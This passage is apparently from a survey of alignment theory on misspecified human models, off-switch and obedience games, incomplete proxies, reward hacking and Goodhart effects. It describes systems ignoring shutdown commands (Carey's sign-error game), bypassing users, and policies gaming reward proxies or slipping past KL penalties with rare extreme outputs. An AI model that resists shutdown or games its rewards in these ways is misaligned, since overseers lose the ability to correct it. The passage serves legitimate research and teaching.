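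A system can also rely too heavily on its model of people. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that what a robot learns from an action depends on the whole policy it assumes the person follows, including what they would have done in other circumstances. A booking system that assumes its user would cancel any unwanted table will treat silence as approval, even if the user never saw the message about the booking.

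Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied a robot that receives a series of orders, infers from them what the person wants, and decides whether to obey. If its model is right and the person sometimes errs, the best such robot does better on average than one that always obeys. It can only do better by sometimes disobeying, and as it learns more, it ends up following only the orders that are in fact best.

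They then gave the robot the wrong list of features, which are the properties of an action that the person might care about. When features were missing, the robot disobeyed more than it should have, and sometimes did worse than if it had obeyed every order. When irrelevant features were added, it obeyed more than a robot with the right list, but still did better than one that obeyed every order.

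Missing features are worse than extra ones. Suppose the booking system's model includes only the price of each restaurant and assumes that the user either likes or dislikes expense. Three restaurants cost £20, £30 and £40, and the user orders the £30 one because it is quiet. A user who disliked expense would want the £20 restaurant, and one who liked it would want the £40 one, so neither taste explains the order. The system therefore treats it as a slip and books a different restaurant. If the model also included noise, a preference for quiet could explain the order. Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to err towards too many features, much as Freedman and colleagues advise about lists of options.

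*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a game in which a programming error removes a system's incentive to shut down. A risky action is worth either 2 or −50 to the person, with equal probability, and a safe action is worth 1. The person knows which value is right and can advise the system. But in one case in ten, the programmers have made a sign error, and the system calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54.

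The faulty system is still uncertain, but only about whether the action is good or extremely good. It takes the risky action whatever the person advises, and it ignores an instruction to shut down because shutting down is worth 0 and it believes the action is worth more. The loss of 50 occurs in 5% of games, which is an average loss of 2.5 per game. No game can gain the person more than 2, so they expect to lose overall whatever they do.

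Carey notes that a wrong prior (the system's starting probabilities) could easily cause the same failure. For example, if the system gives the truth a starting probability of zero, no amount of evidence can raise it.

Carey's game has a positive value again if engineers hard-code the system to shut down on command. The person orders the safe action and switches the system off if it disobeys. In nine cases out of ten this earns 1, and in the other it earns 0, for an average of 0.9. But the protection fails if the system can avoid the states in which the button works. Rewarding the system heavily for shutting down doesn't solve this, because it then shuts down even when nothing is wrong.

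### Noticing that no hypothesis fits

A system might protect itself against a wrong model of people by checking whether the model can explain what they do. Milli and colleagues proposed a trial period in which the robot obeys its first ten orders. For each order, it checks whether a preference estimate based on that order alone would have led it to choose the action it was ordered to take. If the robot's model includes the right features, the two actions should nearly always match. If they differ too often, the robot goes on obeying. In simulations, this robot did better than one without a trial period when features were missing from the model, and equally well when none were missing.

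Carey objects that the check relies on other parts of the model being right. Suppose a robot can't distinguish a good action from a bad one and records both as the same action. The person always chooses the good one, so the robot predicts every choice perfectly and passes the check, but then carries out the bad one.

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) tested a related idea on a real robot arm. The robot estimates the β in its Boltzmann-rational model of the person instead of assuming a fixed value. If a correction looks close to random under every objective the robot can represent, it estimates a low β and learns little from the correction.

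When someone pushes the arm, the robot compares the push with the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. Pushing straight down is an efficient way to lower a cup. Straightening a tilted cup may also lower it a little, but inefficiently, which suggests the person wasn't trying to change its height.

Twelve people corrected the arm as it carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. In half of the tasks, the robot had no feature for the fault they were correcting. In those tasks, a robot with a fixed β learned the wrong things about other features. A robot using the new method avoided this and ended significantly closer to the intended behaviour, but it still couldn't learn to fix the fault. In the other tasks, there was no significant difference. The participants reported less unwanted learning with the new method, but they didn't rate it significantly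 better at completing the task.

The method also failed when people demonstrated how to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which the robot had no feature for. Some of their movements also kept the cup away from a laptop, which the robot did have a feature for. From one such movement, it inferred with high confidence that the person was protecting the laptop. Bobu and colleagues add that their method can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people choose.

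They also warn that detection gets harder as the robot considers more possible objectives, because a wrong one will often fit. This limits the advice to add features, because a longer list is less likely to omit something important but makes any omission harder to notice.

A robot that notices a gap must still decide how to respond. Bobu and colleagues suggest that, depending on the setting, it could either stop and ask or ignore the correction and continue its task. Ignoring the person is harmless if they nudged the robot by accident, but may be harmful if they were reaching for the off switch.

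### Which errors uncertainty can absorb

Dragan co-wrote the papers on inverse reward design, the off switch, obedience and corrections. In *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (2024), Dragan says that uncertainty helps with accidental correlations. If people happen to prefer answers with emojis, a system with a single best guess may conclude that they want emojis, while an uncertain one can allow for other reasons. Uncertainty also helps with things that are good only in small amounts. People may approve of a little persuasion, but this isn't evidence that they would approve of a lot. In both cases, as in the lava example, the data don't settle what people want.

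Uncertainty about the objective doesn't help when feedback is systematically biased, because the system can become confident in the wrong answer. Suppose the booking system gets tables by secretly cancelling other people's reservations. The user would mind, but sees only the table and approves. The system assumes that the user knows how it got the table, and would approve 90% of the time if they didn't mind and 10% if they did. After three approvals, the system's odds that the user doesn't mind have gone from even to 729 to 1, so it has almost no reason to ask. A system that learned faster but had the same model of the user would reach the wrong conclusion sooner.

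*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) proposes giving less weight to rewards where both the models and the people are uncertain. This could reduce the influence of doubtful rewards, but here too, a bias that everyone shares may not show up as uncertainty.

Even a correct model of a perfectly rational person doesn't guarantee deference, as Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, showed. In their example, an assistant has code for deleting files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the assistant knows whether the code is of the legacy or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely:

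| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user does best to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. If the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average payoff is 1.75. The user benefits from being bypassed here, so this isn't a harm in itself. But people want an off switch partly in case the assistant's model is wrong, and an assistant that bypasses them when its model is right will also bypass them when its model is wrong. Garber and colleagues also found that giving the person more information can make the assistant defer less.

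Neth (2025) argues in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that an uncertain system might also not defer because it doesn't value learning, or because it isn't certain that deferring would teach it what people actually prefer. *The Specification Trap* (2025) makes the more basic objection that a system unsure which utility function a person has still assumes they have one, and no such function exists if some human values can't be compared on a single scale.

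The need for an accurate human model is also a practical obstacle. *AssistanceZero* (2025) shows that complex assistance games can be tractable, but notes that the human models in earlier work can differ significantly from real behaviour. An assistant that misunderstands how people communicate may do badly with real users.

Carey's alternative is a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that works even if the prior or the reward function is wrong. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) takes a related approach. It proves that, across a broad class of environments, no single reward function can meet all five of its criteria for a system that accepts correction. It therefore proposes separate safety objectives that take strict priority over the task, so that no reward for a booking, however large, could outweigh an instruction to stop.

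## Proofs about pursuing an incomplete objective to its limit

Suppose a system treats its objective as certain, but the objective covers only some of the things people value. *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, proves several results about the eventual outcome if such a system keeps optimising.

The model represents the state of the world as a list of numbers, one for each attribute that people care about. More of any attribute is better but uses more of a limited stock of resources, and each attribute has a minimum value. The system receives a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes and rises whenever one of them rises. The other attributes are called "unmentioned". The system changes the world gradually, along a path that is almost unrestricted, until the proxy is as high as resources allow. It has no false beliefs, so any harm comes from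 the objective alone.

### Where the unmentioned attributes end up

Theorem 1 states that if the system settles at some state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its minimum there. To prove this, suppose the system had settled while one of these attributes was still above its minimum. It could lower that attribute slightly without changing the proxy, which would free some resources. It could then use those resources to increase an attribute that the proxy includes, and the proxy would rise. So the proxy wasn't at its maximum, and the system couldn't have settled there.

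Neth points out that this proof does not assume that people value what the proxy counts. It therefore also applies to a proxy that people chose only because it used to correlate with what they wanted. If a school cares about learning but maximises test scores, and the two compete for the same hours, learning falls to its minimum.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of these four quantities. The sum of their squares can be at most 100, which represents users' limited attention and limited screen space. Because revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard to measure, the designers use revenue plus engagement as the proxy.

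Suppose that every minimum is zero and that the system starts at (3, 3, 5, 5), with the attributes in the order above. One path it could take is this:

| State | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 3, 5, 5) | 6 | 16 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 |
| (6, 6, 3.74, 3.74) | 12 | 19.5 |
| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 16 |
| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The early gains in the proxy don't reduce diversity or well-being, because the squares at the start add up to only 68, which leaves resources to spare. After (5, 5, 5, 5), the best possible state, every gain in the proxy lowers diversity and well-being by more and more. At first a small gain in revenue lowers diversity by an equal amount, but at (7, 7, 1, 1) it lowers diversity by seven times the gain. Raising the proxy by the last 0.14 points lowers utility by almost 1.9 points.

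A more complete proxy does less damage here. If the designers add diversity to the proxy, the system ends with three attributes at about 5.8 and well-being at zero. Utility is then 17.3, which is higher than at the start but still below 20.

### When the result is worse than the start

Theorem 1 doesn't show that anyone is harmed. In one of Neth's cases above, maximising an incomplete proxy leads to the best possible state. Theorem 2 gives a condition under which the losses have no limit if the minimums are low enough.

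In Neth's earlier example, where the proxy counts happiness but not beauty, the total of the two ended at 4.25, with beauty at its minimum of zero. If beauty could fall to −10, the total would be about −5.7, and if it could fall to −100, about −95.7. Happiness would hardly improve, because it can't exceed 4.33 however much beauty the system gives up.

The condition in Theorem 2 is that, for every utility level u, the set of states that resources allow and that have utility of at least u is compact, meaning closed and bounded. This set ignores the minimums on attributes. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction must either exhaust resources or take utility below u. If the condition holds, maximising any incomplete proxy eventually takes utility to u or lower, provided that the minimum of an unmentioned attribute is low enough. If it fails, a system can maximise some incomplete proxy without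 this happening.

The condition fails in Neth's harmless case because swapping the less valuable good for the more valuable one remains beneficial no matter how much has already been swapped. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the condition usually holds when an attribute becomes less valuable, or harder to increase, as its amount grows.

A reviewer of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, objected that its results depend heavily on its assumptions. In the reviewer's paraphrase, Theorem 2 is close to a tautology: moving very far must be very costly unless it is possible to move very far without great cost. The criticism is fair in that the theorem is not very surprising, but the theorem still gives anyone who defends an incomplete proxy a definite question to answer, whether the trades the proxy encourages ever stop being worthwhile.

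Neth has two other objections. One is that the theorem shows what would happen if the minimums were low enough, and they may not be. In the happiness example, someone who starts with two units of each would lose only if the minimum for beauty were below about −0.26.

Neth also objects that the condition excludes every utility function with a lower limit. If utility can't fall below some level, the theorem's set of states at least that good includes every state, even those with arbitrarily low attributes. Yet a proxy can fail without causing unlimited losses. Neth rescales the total of happiness and beauty to lie between 0 and 1 without changing the order of any two states. Maximising happiness does just as badly by that order as before, but the condition no longer holds. Theorem 2 therefore leaves out many ordinary cases of harm, although this doesn't refute it, since a result about unlimited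 losses can't apply where losses have a limit.

Neth therefore proposes two other conditions:

- **Minimal Balance:** in every best possible state, at least one unmentioned attribute is above its minimum.
- **Actual Balance:** some unmentioned attribute is above its minimum now, and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one.

Maximising the proxy misses the best state if Minimal Balance holds, and leads to a state worse than the starting one if Actual Balance holds (Theorem 1). In the example, the best state has about 3.32 units of each good, so Minimal Balance holds wherever the system starts. Actual Balance holds for someone who starts with three units of each, because their utility of 6 is higher than any possible without beauty. It fails for someone who starts with two units of each, because their utility of 4 is below the 4.25 that happiness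 alone can provide.

Neth's conditions also require less information about what people want. Actual Balance depends only on how states rank, and Minimal Balance only on which states are best. Neth defends Actual Balance by arguing that the world is already somewhat well-rounded, so minimising something important would make it worse. This is plausible for a system released into a community that works reasonably well, but less so for one that takes over when conditions are already disastrous.

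Actual Balance is also stricter than it needs to be. In the content example, the system ends up worse than it started even though Actual Balance doesn't hold. With well-being at zero, the other three attributes could still bring utility to 17.3, more than the original 16. The harm occurs because the proxy also leaves out diversity.

These results describe the state that a system approaches, not how soon the harm arrives. Neth notes that working out the speed requires further assumptions about the path. On the path in the table, utility doesn't fall below its starting level until the proxy has reached 99% of its maximum, so a system too weak to get that far would only have helped. But the theorem also allows a first move to (3.1, 3.1, 0, 0), which raises the proxy from 6 to 6.2 and cuts utility from 16 to 6.2. Training experiments are needed to find out whether real systems follow a path like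 the one in the table.

### Counting everything but weighing it wrongly

Even if a designer lists every attribute people value, the proxy may trade them off against one another at the wrong rates. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies proxies of this kind, which rise with each attribute. Maximising such a proxy still leads to a state on the Pareto frontier, where no attribute can rise unless another falls.

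But some points on the frontier may be terrible. Cross and colleagues prove that, when the possible states are bounded, a proxy of this kind can drive utility down to a given level exactly when some point on the frontier is that bad. In their restaurant example, the system's objective includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, but the system could still buy the cheapest ingredients and sacrifice satisfaction completely.

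In the content example, the worst point on the frontier is (10, 0, 0, 0), with a utility of 10. A proxy that counted all four attributes but gave revenue a thousand times the weight of each of the others would lead to a point close to this one. That outcome is worse than the result of leaving out two attributes and weighting the other two equally. Giving revenue only twice the weight of each of the others does much less harm, leading to a utility of 18.9. Cross and colleagues stress that they have shown only that catastrophic proxies exist, and that estimating how likely training is to produce one would require assumptions they don't make.

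### A proxy that can never mislead

Designers might also want the stronger guarantee that improving the proxy never makes things worse. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy "hackable" if one policy has a higher average proxy reward than another but a lower average true reward. Otherwise, the proxy is "unhackable".

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom looks safe, because whenever one of the eight possible sets of cleaned rooms has a higher proxy reward than another, it is at least as good for the owner.

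This safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose one robot always cleans only the kitchen, while another rolls a die each day and cleans the whole house if it gets a six.

| Policy | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always clean only the kitchen | 0 | 1 |
| Clean the whole house one day in six | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The proxy ranks the second robot higher, but the owner is better off with the first.

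A similar argument works in general. By mixing the best and worst policies in different proportions, a system can obtain any average reward between theirs. Cleaning only the kitchen has the same true reward as cleaning the whole house one day in three, but the same proxy reward as never cleaning. Any mixture between those two, such as cleaning the whole house one day in six, is a counterexample because it has a higher proxy reward than cleaning only the kitchen but a lower true reward. Such counterexamples are impossible only if every policy matches the same mixture on both measures, in which case both measures rank all policies identically.

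Skalse and colleagues prove that an unhackable proxy must rank all policies exactly as the true reward does, unless the proxy or the true reward gives every policy the same value. They prove this for policies that can depend on the past, and use a different argument for policies that depend only on the current state. The result still holds if we consider only policies that do nearly as well as possible on the proxy, or only policies that are almost free of randomness. But if the system can choose only from a finite list of policies, there is always an unhackable proxy that does not give them all the same value and does not rank them exactly as the true reward does.

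This standard is extremely demanding, and Skalse and colleagues say it is arguably too strict. A proxy can fail it because of a policy with a low proxy reward and an enormous true reward, even if no search would ever find that policy. In their example, a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to learn to solve climate change. They also say that a hackable proxy won't necessarily lead to hacking. Their theorem rules out a general guarantee for incomplete proxies, but it doesn't establish how often such proxies fail.

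*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a more practical standard, which compares the true reward after optimisation with the true reward under a base policy. By that standard, the die-rolling robot is a failure if it replaces one that always cleaned the kitchen, but an improvement if it replaces one that never cleaned anything. The standard is closer to Actual Balance, which also depends on the starting point.

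### Changing the proxy

These results all assume a fixed proxy, but in practice people revise objectives. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that revision can work, but only under strong assumptions. If a system might waste resources, for instance by severely harming a community's well-being for a tiny gain in revenue, switching it off immediately gives the best guarantee. They therefore assume an efficient system, which lowers an attribute missing from the proxy only when doing so helps raise one the proxy includes.

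People then need to know each attribute's sensitivity, which is how much utility a little more of it adds per unit of resources. At (7, 7, 1, 1) in the content example, diversity and well-being are seven times as sensitive as revenue and engagement. By Theorem 3, if the proxy counts the most sensitive attributes, any sufficiently small, efficient improvement in the proxy also improves utility. The designers should therefore switch the proxy to diversity and well-being. But they must change it again by the time the system gets back to (5, 5, 5, 5), or it will continue to (0, 0, 7.07, 7.07), which is as bad as the outcome they were trying to avoid. The guarantee therefore requires the system to change the world slowly enough for people to react in time.

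A further result guarantees the best possible outcome if the proxy always counts the most and the least sensitive attributes and the system holds all the others constant. From (7, 7, 1, 1), the system might first trade revenue for diversity until both are at 5, which raises utility from 16 to 18. Doing the same with engagement and well-being then raises it to 20.

Neth objects that this assumes people can measure every attribute and its sensitivity, even though they used a proxy because measurement was difficult. A reviewer of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* made much the same point, adding that anyone who knew the true utility function could give it to the system. The reviewer also doubted that holding unmentioned attributes constant is desirable. For example, if nobody mentions the height of a growing tree, the system has to keep cutting it back.

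These objections are strong against the exact procedure, since the designers in the example left out well-being because they couldn't measure it. But people may be able to tell which of two outcomes is better without measuring either. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) uses such comparisons to correct a proxy. Its method trains a policy on the current proxy, has people compare the policy's behaviour with that of a reference policy, and uses their judgements to learn a correction to add to the proxy. It then repeats the process with the corrected proxy.

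Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method in four simulations: setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin to a diabetic patient, controlling traffic and watering tomatoes. It beat the reference policy in all four and did at least as well as every alternative they tried, including learning a reward function from scratch. They also proved that once the policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof assumes that comparisons are noiseless and based on how far each course of action falls short of the best one, which they call a strong assumption.

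The experiments largely don't address the measurement problem, because the simulators generated the comparisons from the true reward function, whereas real people can't report damage they don't notice. Training for longer on the corrected proxy did no harm in the traffic and pandemic simulations, but performance eventually deteriorated in the insulin simulation.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* likewise suggests that continually updating the objective might avoid its pessimistic conclusions, which apply to objectives fixed in advance. It does not establish when updating would be enough.

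### Stopping when things get worse

Neth's preferred remedy requires less knowledge, because people only need to know whether true utility is rising or falling. They let the system pursue their best proxy, stop it when utility starts to fall, and look for a better proxy. This rule doesn't guarantee an improvement, since utility might fall from the first step, and it won't necessarily lead to the best state. It is also informal, unlike the mathematical rules for stopping early that other researchers have derived for reinforcement learning.

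In the content example, the rule works very well if people notice the decline soon after (5, 5, 5, 5). If the harm to the community takes a year to show, and the system reaches (7, 7, 1, 1) in the meantime, they have already lost everything they gained. People may also misread the cause of a decline. Neth points out that utility can fall because of a natural disaster or someone else's hostile acts while the system is still helping, in which case stopping it makes matters worse. Noticing the problem doesn't help if the system resists being switched off, or if legal or institutional rules require people to keep pursuing the target.

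## Proofs about stronger optimisation and larger errors

Even with a correct objective, a system that searches harder is more likely to find an option that looks good only because of an error. The damage depends on how large the biggest errors are and whether they are related to the options' true value.

### The optimiser's curse

Even if the booking system's estimates of restaurants are right on average, it will tend to overrate the one it books. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, and Ben-Haim (2019) gives a short proof in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. The chosen restaurant's estimate is at least as high as the truly best restaurant's, and its true value is no higher. The system therefore overrates its choice by at least as much as it overrates the best restaurant. Its estimate of the best restaurant is right on average, so it overrates its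 choice by zero or more on average.

If every restaurant is truly worth 0 and the estimates have standard normal errors (a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1), the system overrates the best-looking of 10 restaurants by about 1.54 on average. With 100 restaurants the figure is 2.51, and with 1,000 it is 3.24.

This does no harm while all the restaurants are equally good. But suppose staying at home is worth 1, and the system books whenever some restaurant's estimate is higher than that. It books wrongly 40% of the time if it searches three restaurants, 82% if it searches ten, and almost always if it searches a thousand. Searching more does more harm here, even though the objective is correct. A company that buys houses based on its own price forecasts, as the American firm Zillow did, runs the same risk.

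Real differences between the options reduce the problem. Smith and Winkler considered three options with evenly spaced true values. When the spacing equals the standard deviation of the errors, the decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time and overrates the choice by 0.54. With twice that spacing, the figures are 92% and 0.21. The original paper gave the overrating as 0.22 and 0.05, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected after finding a mistake in their simulation.

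If the restaurants' true values also follow a standard normal distribution, searching more of them helps the user, but only half of the promised gain is real:

| Restaurants searched | Average estimate for the one chosen | Its average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

The system can correct for this by treating each estimate as evidence and combining it with prior information about restaurants in general. Here that means halving every estimate. This doesn't change the ranking, but it stops the system from overestimating a restaurant when comparing it with an evening at home.

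The ranking can change when some estimates are more reliable than others. Suppose a familiar restaurant has an estimate of 2 with a standard error of 0.5, and an unfamiliar one has an estimate of 4 with a standard error of 2. The corrected estimates are 1.6 and 0.8, so the system should book the familiar one. Smith and Winkler show that this correction removes the curse, but Ben-Haim asks where the necessary probabilities would come from. The corrections will be wrong if the system uses a wrong model of how restaurants vary or of how large its own errors are.

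Greater capability can therefore reduce the curse or worsen it. A system that searches more restaurants with the same accuracy overestimates the value of its choice by a wider margin. But if it searches 1,000 restaurants and halves its errors, its choice has an estimated value of about 3.6 and a true value of about 2.9.

### When a few errors are enormous

Very large errors are extremely rare when errors follow a bell curve. Suppose instead that one restaurant in a thousand has a corrupted record, which adds a random amount between 10 and 1,000 to its estimate, and that all other estimates are exact. True values vary as before.

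| Restaurants searched | Chance of at least one corrupted record | Average true value of the choice |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.52 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | about 0 |

At first, searching harder finds better restaurants. Later it mostly finds corrupted records, and the user might as well have chosen at random.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study heavy-tailed errors, for which the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. When two independent heavy-tailed quantities have a huge sum, usually one is huge and the other is ordinary. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are independent of true value and have a sufficiently heavier tail, selecting for ever higher scores brings the average true value back to what it was without selection. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart",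 though people end up no worse off than if the system had not optimised at all. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds a worse result when the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, because true value then falls as the score rises among the top scores.

A KL penalty doesn't rule out this failure. Suppose that under the reference policy, the chance of a score above t is 1/t³. A new policy could behave like the reference policy, except that in 1% of cases it produces a score above 10,000. This raises the average score by at least 100, for a KL divergence of about 0.22. If the new policy instead produces a score above 1,000,000 in 0.01% of cases, the average still rises by at least 100, but the KL divergence is only about 0.003. By making the extreme scores rarer and larger, a policy can achieve any gain in the proxy with almost no KL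 divergence. The policy's true value hardly changes, because it almost always behaves like the reference policy.

With scores that follow a standard bell curve, by contrast, a KL divergence of 0.003 allows a gain of at most 0.08. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty towards zero makes the average true value grow without limit if the errors and true values are independent and have light tails, and true value has no upper limit.

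The heavy-tailed result shows only that such policies exist, not that training will produce them. Kwa and colleagues think that under an ordinary KL penalty, the score and the divergence would more likely both keep growing, and true value might grow with them. They consider failure more likely when developers cap the divergence or adjust the penalty to hit a target. Capping the score would prevent this failure, but it creates a new specification error wherever extreme results matter. For example, a trading system with capped rewards has no incentive to prefer a large loss over a ruinous one.

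### Testing real reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two publicly available reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion, for heavy-tailed scores. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the units of text that language models process), and also used the larger model to score 16,000 short texts written by a chatbot. The smaller model's scores looked roughly normally distributed, and so did the larger model's scores for the chatbot's texts. The larger model's scores for random tokens were ambiguous.

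Because random sampling rarely finds extremes, they also searched for token sequences that the larger model would score as highly as possible. A policy that used the best of these 1% of the time would raise its average score by only about 0.026, with a KL divergence of 13.35, so a KL penalty would easily outweigh the gain.

Light-tailed scores are reassuring because they suggest light-tailed errors, but the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible texts and the models were small. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that optimising small reward models eventually lowered true performance, which shouldn't happen if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value. Kwa and colleagues think this probably happened because the errors are not independent.

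Kwa and colleagues give an example in which dependence alone causes trouble. The system scores very good and very bad restaurants exactly, but its scores for middling ones, with true values between −1 and 1, have an error with a standard deviation of 2. The errors average zero at every level of quality, and none has a heavy tail. Yet nearly all the highest scores belong to middling restaurants, because only those have errors. They give the eventual true value as 0, but it should be 1, the top of the middling range, because a better restaurant needs a smaller error to reach the same score. The example still shows that dependence is the cause, since true value would have kept rising with independent errors of the same size.

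Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, work out two cases of dependence exactly. When the true value and the error are both normal, the average true value among options with scores above a high threshold m is approximately:

m × (variance of value + covariance) ÷ (variance of value + variance of error + 2 × covariance)

With equal variances and no covariance, the fraction is one half, as in the table of restaurants above. As long as true value varies more than the error, the fraction is positive and stronger selection helps, whatever the covariance. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case "benign", although the proxy becomes almost useless for telling the top options apart. If the error varies more, the fraction can be negative. With variances of 1 for value and 4 for error, and a covariance of −1.5, each extra point of score comes with a quarter-point loss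 of true value.

In their other case, the errors follow a power law and the worst options tend to have the largest errors. Selecting for high scores then drives true value towards its minimum. With the errors on a standard scale, selecting with a score threshold of 10 gives an average true value of about 0.01 for one tail and about 0.001 for a lighter one. The lighter tail does more harm here because a large error then implies an even worse option. To predict the damage, developers therefore need to know which options the errors favour as well as how thick the tail is.

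### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways that selecting or acting on a proxy can break its relationship with a goal. Garrabrant had already proposed remedies for each in his 2017 blog post *Goodhart Taxonomy*.

| Form | Why the proxy misleads | Example | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | High scores reflect luck as well as value | A top-rated restaurant had a lucky month | Expect less than the score promises |
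| Extremal | The relationship breaks down at extreme values | Price indicates quality up to £40, but not at £300 | Choose a high score, but not an extreme one |
| Causal | Changing the proxy doesn't change the goal | Happy diners tip well, so the system adds bigger tips | Check what causes what, or choose without intervening |
| Adversarial | Someone else exploits the proxy | Restaurants offer free desserts for five stars | Keep the proxy secret, which may work against ordinary adversaries |

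The optimiser's curse is an example of the regressional form of Goodhart's law. *Goodhart Taxonomy* calls this form the most benign and advises choosing the highest-scoring option anyway, because it is still the best bet. Independent heavy-tailed errors are also regressional, because the system again selects for noise, but in their case the advice fails. In the example with corrupted records, a restaurant with an estimate of 3 is a far better bet than one with an estimate of 500.

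*Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests using Bayesian reasoning to correct regressional errors. This works even when some records are corrupted, if the system's model allows for such records. A system that has never encountered one has no basis for discounting the 500, and its failure is better described as extremal. *Embedded Agency* describes extremal failures as harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as the search gets stronger.

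*Goodhart Taxonomy* gives a geometric example. Suppose more expensive restaurants tend to be better, but all possible combinations of price and quality lie inside a circle centred on the average. A system that looks at a few restaurants and picks the most expensive will usually pick a good one. If it looks at enough restaurants, it will pick one near the point of the circle with the highest price, where quality is exactly average. The correlation between price and quality across ordinary restaurants doesn't affect where that point is.

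These forms can also occur together. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* notes that longer answers may be better only because informative answers tend to be long, in which case a policy that makes answers longer without making them more informative produces a causal failure. The paper also says that its models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and that the trends it measured may not hold for models that can.

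### A rule for stopping early

If search first helps and then harms, developers need to know when to stop. Jacek Karwowski and colleagues derived a stopping rule in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They describe a policy by how often it leads to each combination of situation and action. The frequencies achievable in a given environment form a shape with flat sides and sharp corners. A reward function corresponds to a direction, and a policy's average reward depends on how far it lies in that direction.

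Suppose the directions of the proxy and the true reward are 60° apart. A system that raises the proxy as fast as possible starts out in the proxy's direction, and each unit of movement adds 1 to the proxy and 0.5 to the true reward. When it reaches a side of the shape, it must turn to follow that side. If it turns 20° further from the true reward's direction, it is heading 80° away from that direction, and the true reward still rises by 0.17 per unit. If it turns 40° further, it is heading 100° away, and the true reward falls by 0.17 per unit while the proxy still rises by 0.77.

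Someone who knows that the two directions are at most θ apart can therefore stop the system once it has turned by 90° − θ, and the true reward will not fall before that point. They can work out how far the system has turned from how much the proxy's gain has slowed. If θ is 60°, the system should stop when the proxy's gain per unit of movement drops below 87% of its initial rate. If θ is 10°, it can continue until the rate drops below 17%.

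The rule is cautious, because turning away from the proxy may mean turning towards the true reward. It also requires a limit on how wrong the proxy is, which developers may not know. Still, it requires less information than Neth's rule of stopping when true utility falls, because developers need to track only the proxy.

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate the breaking point for general-purpose AI in advance, and that developers therefore need a principled limit on how far they optimise it. They also consider severe failure a plausible default because the conditions for a good outcome are narrow. This claim is weaker than the first. The proofs about light tails rely on demanding assumptions, but failing to meet a sufficient condition for success doesn't make failure likely. The tests of reward models also give some evidence against the most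 extreme kind of error. A limit might still be wise, but it is difficult to choose one without knowing where the breaking point is.

### Penalising unfamiliar situations

*Correlated Proxies*, by Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan, starts from a correlation between the proxy and the true reward. The correlation, r, applies to the situations that arise under a base policy, where the proxy may work well. It may disappear once the system optimises. The paper proves this lower limit on what the optimised policy achieves:

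gain in true reward ≥ (gain in proxy reward − √(1 − r²) × √χ²) ÷ r

Both gains are measured relative to the base policy, in standard deviations of the reward concerned. The χ² (chi-squared) divergence compares how often the two policies lead to each situation. It is the squared proportional change in frequency, averaged over the base policy's situations. The formula subtracts the most that the part of the proxy unrelated to true reward could have contributed to the proxy gain.

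Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy has risen by 1 standard deviation. If √χ² is 1.2, the true reward has risen by at least 0.35 standard deviations. If √χ² is 3, the formula allows a fall of up to 1 standard deviation. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore propose training on the proxy minus a penalty proportional to √χ².

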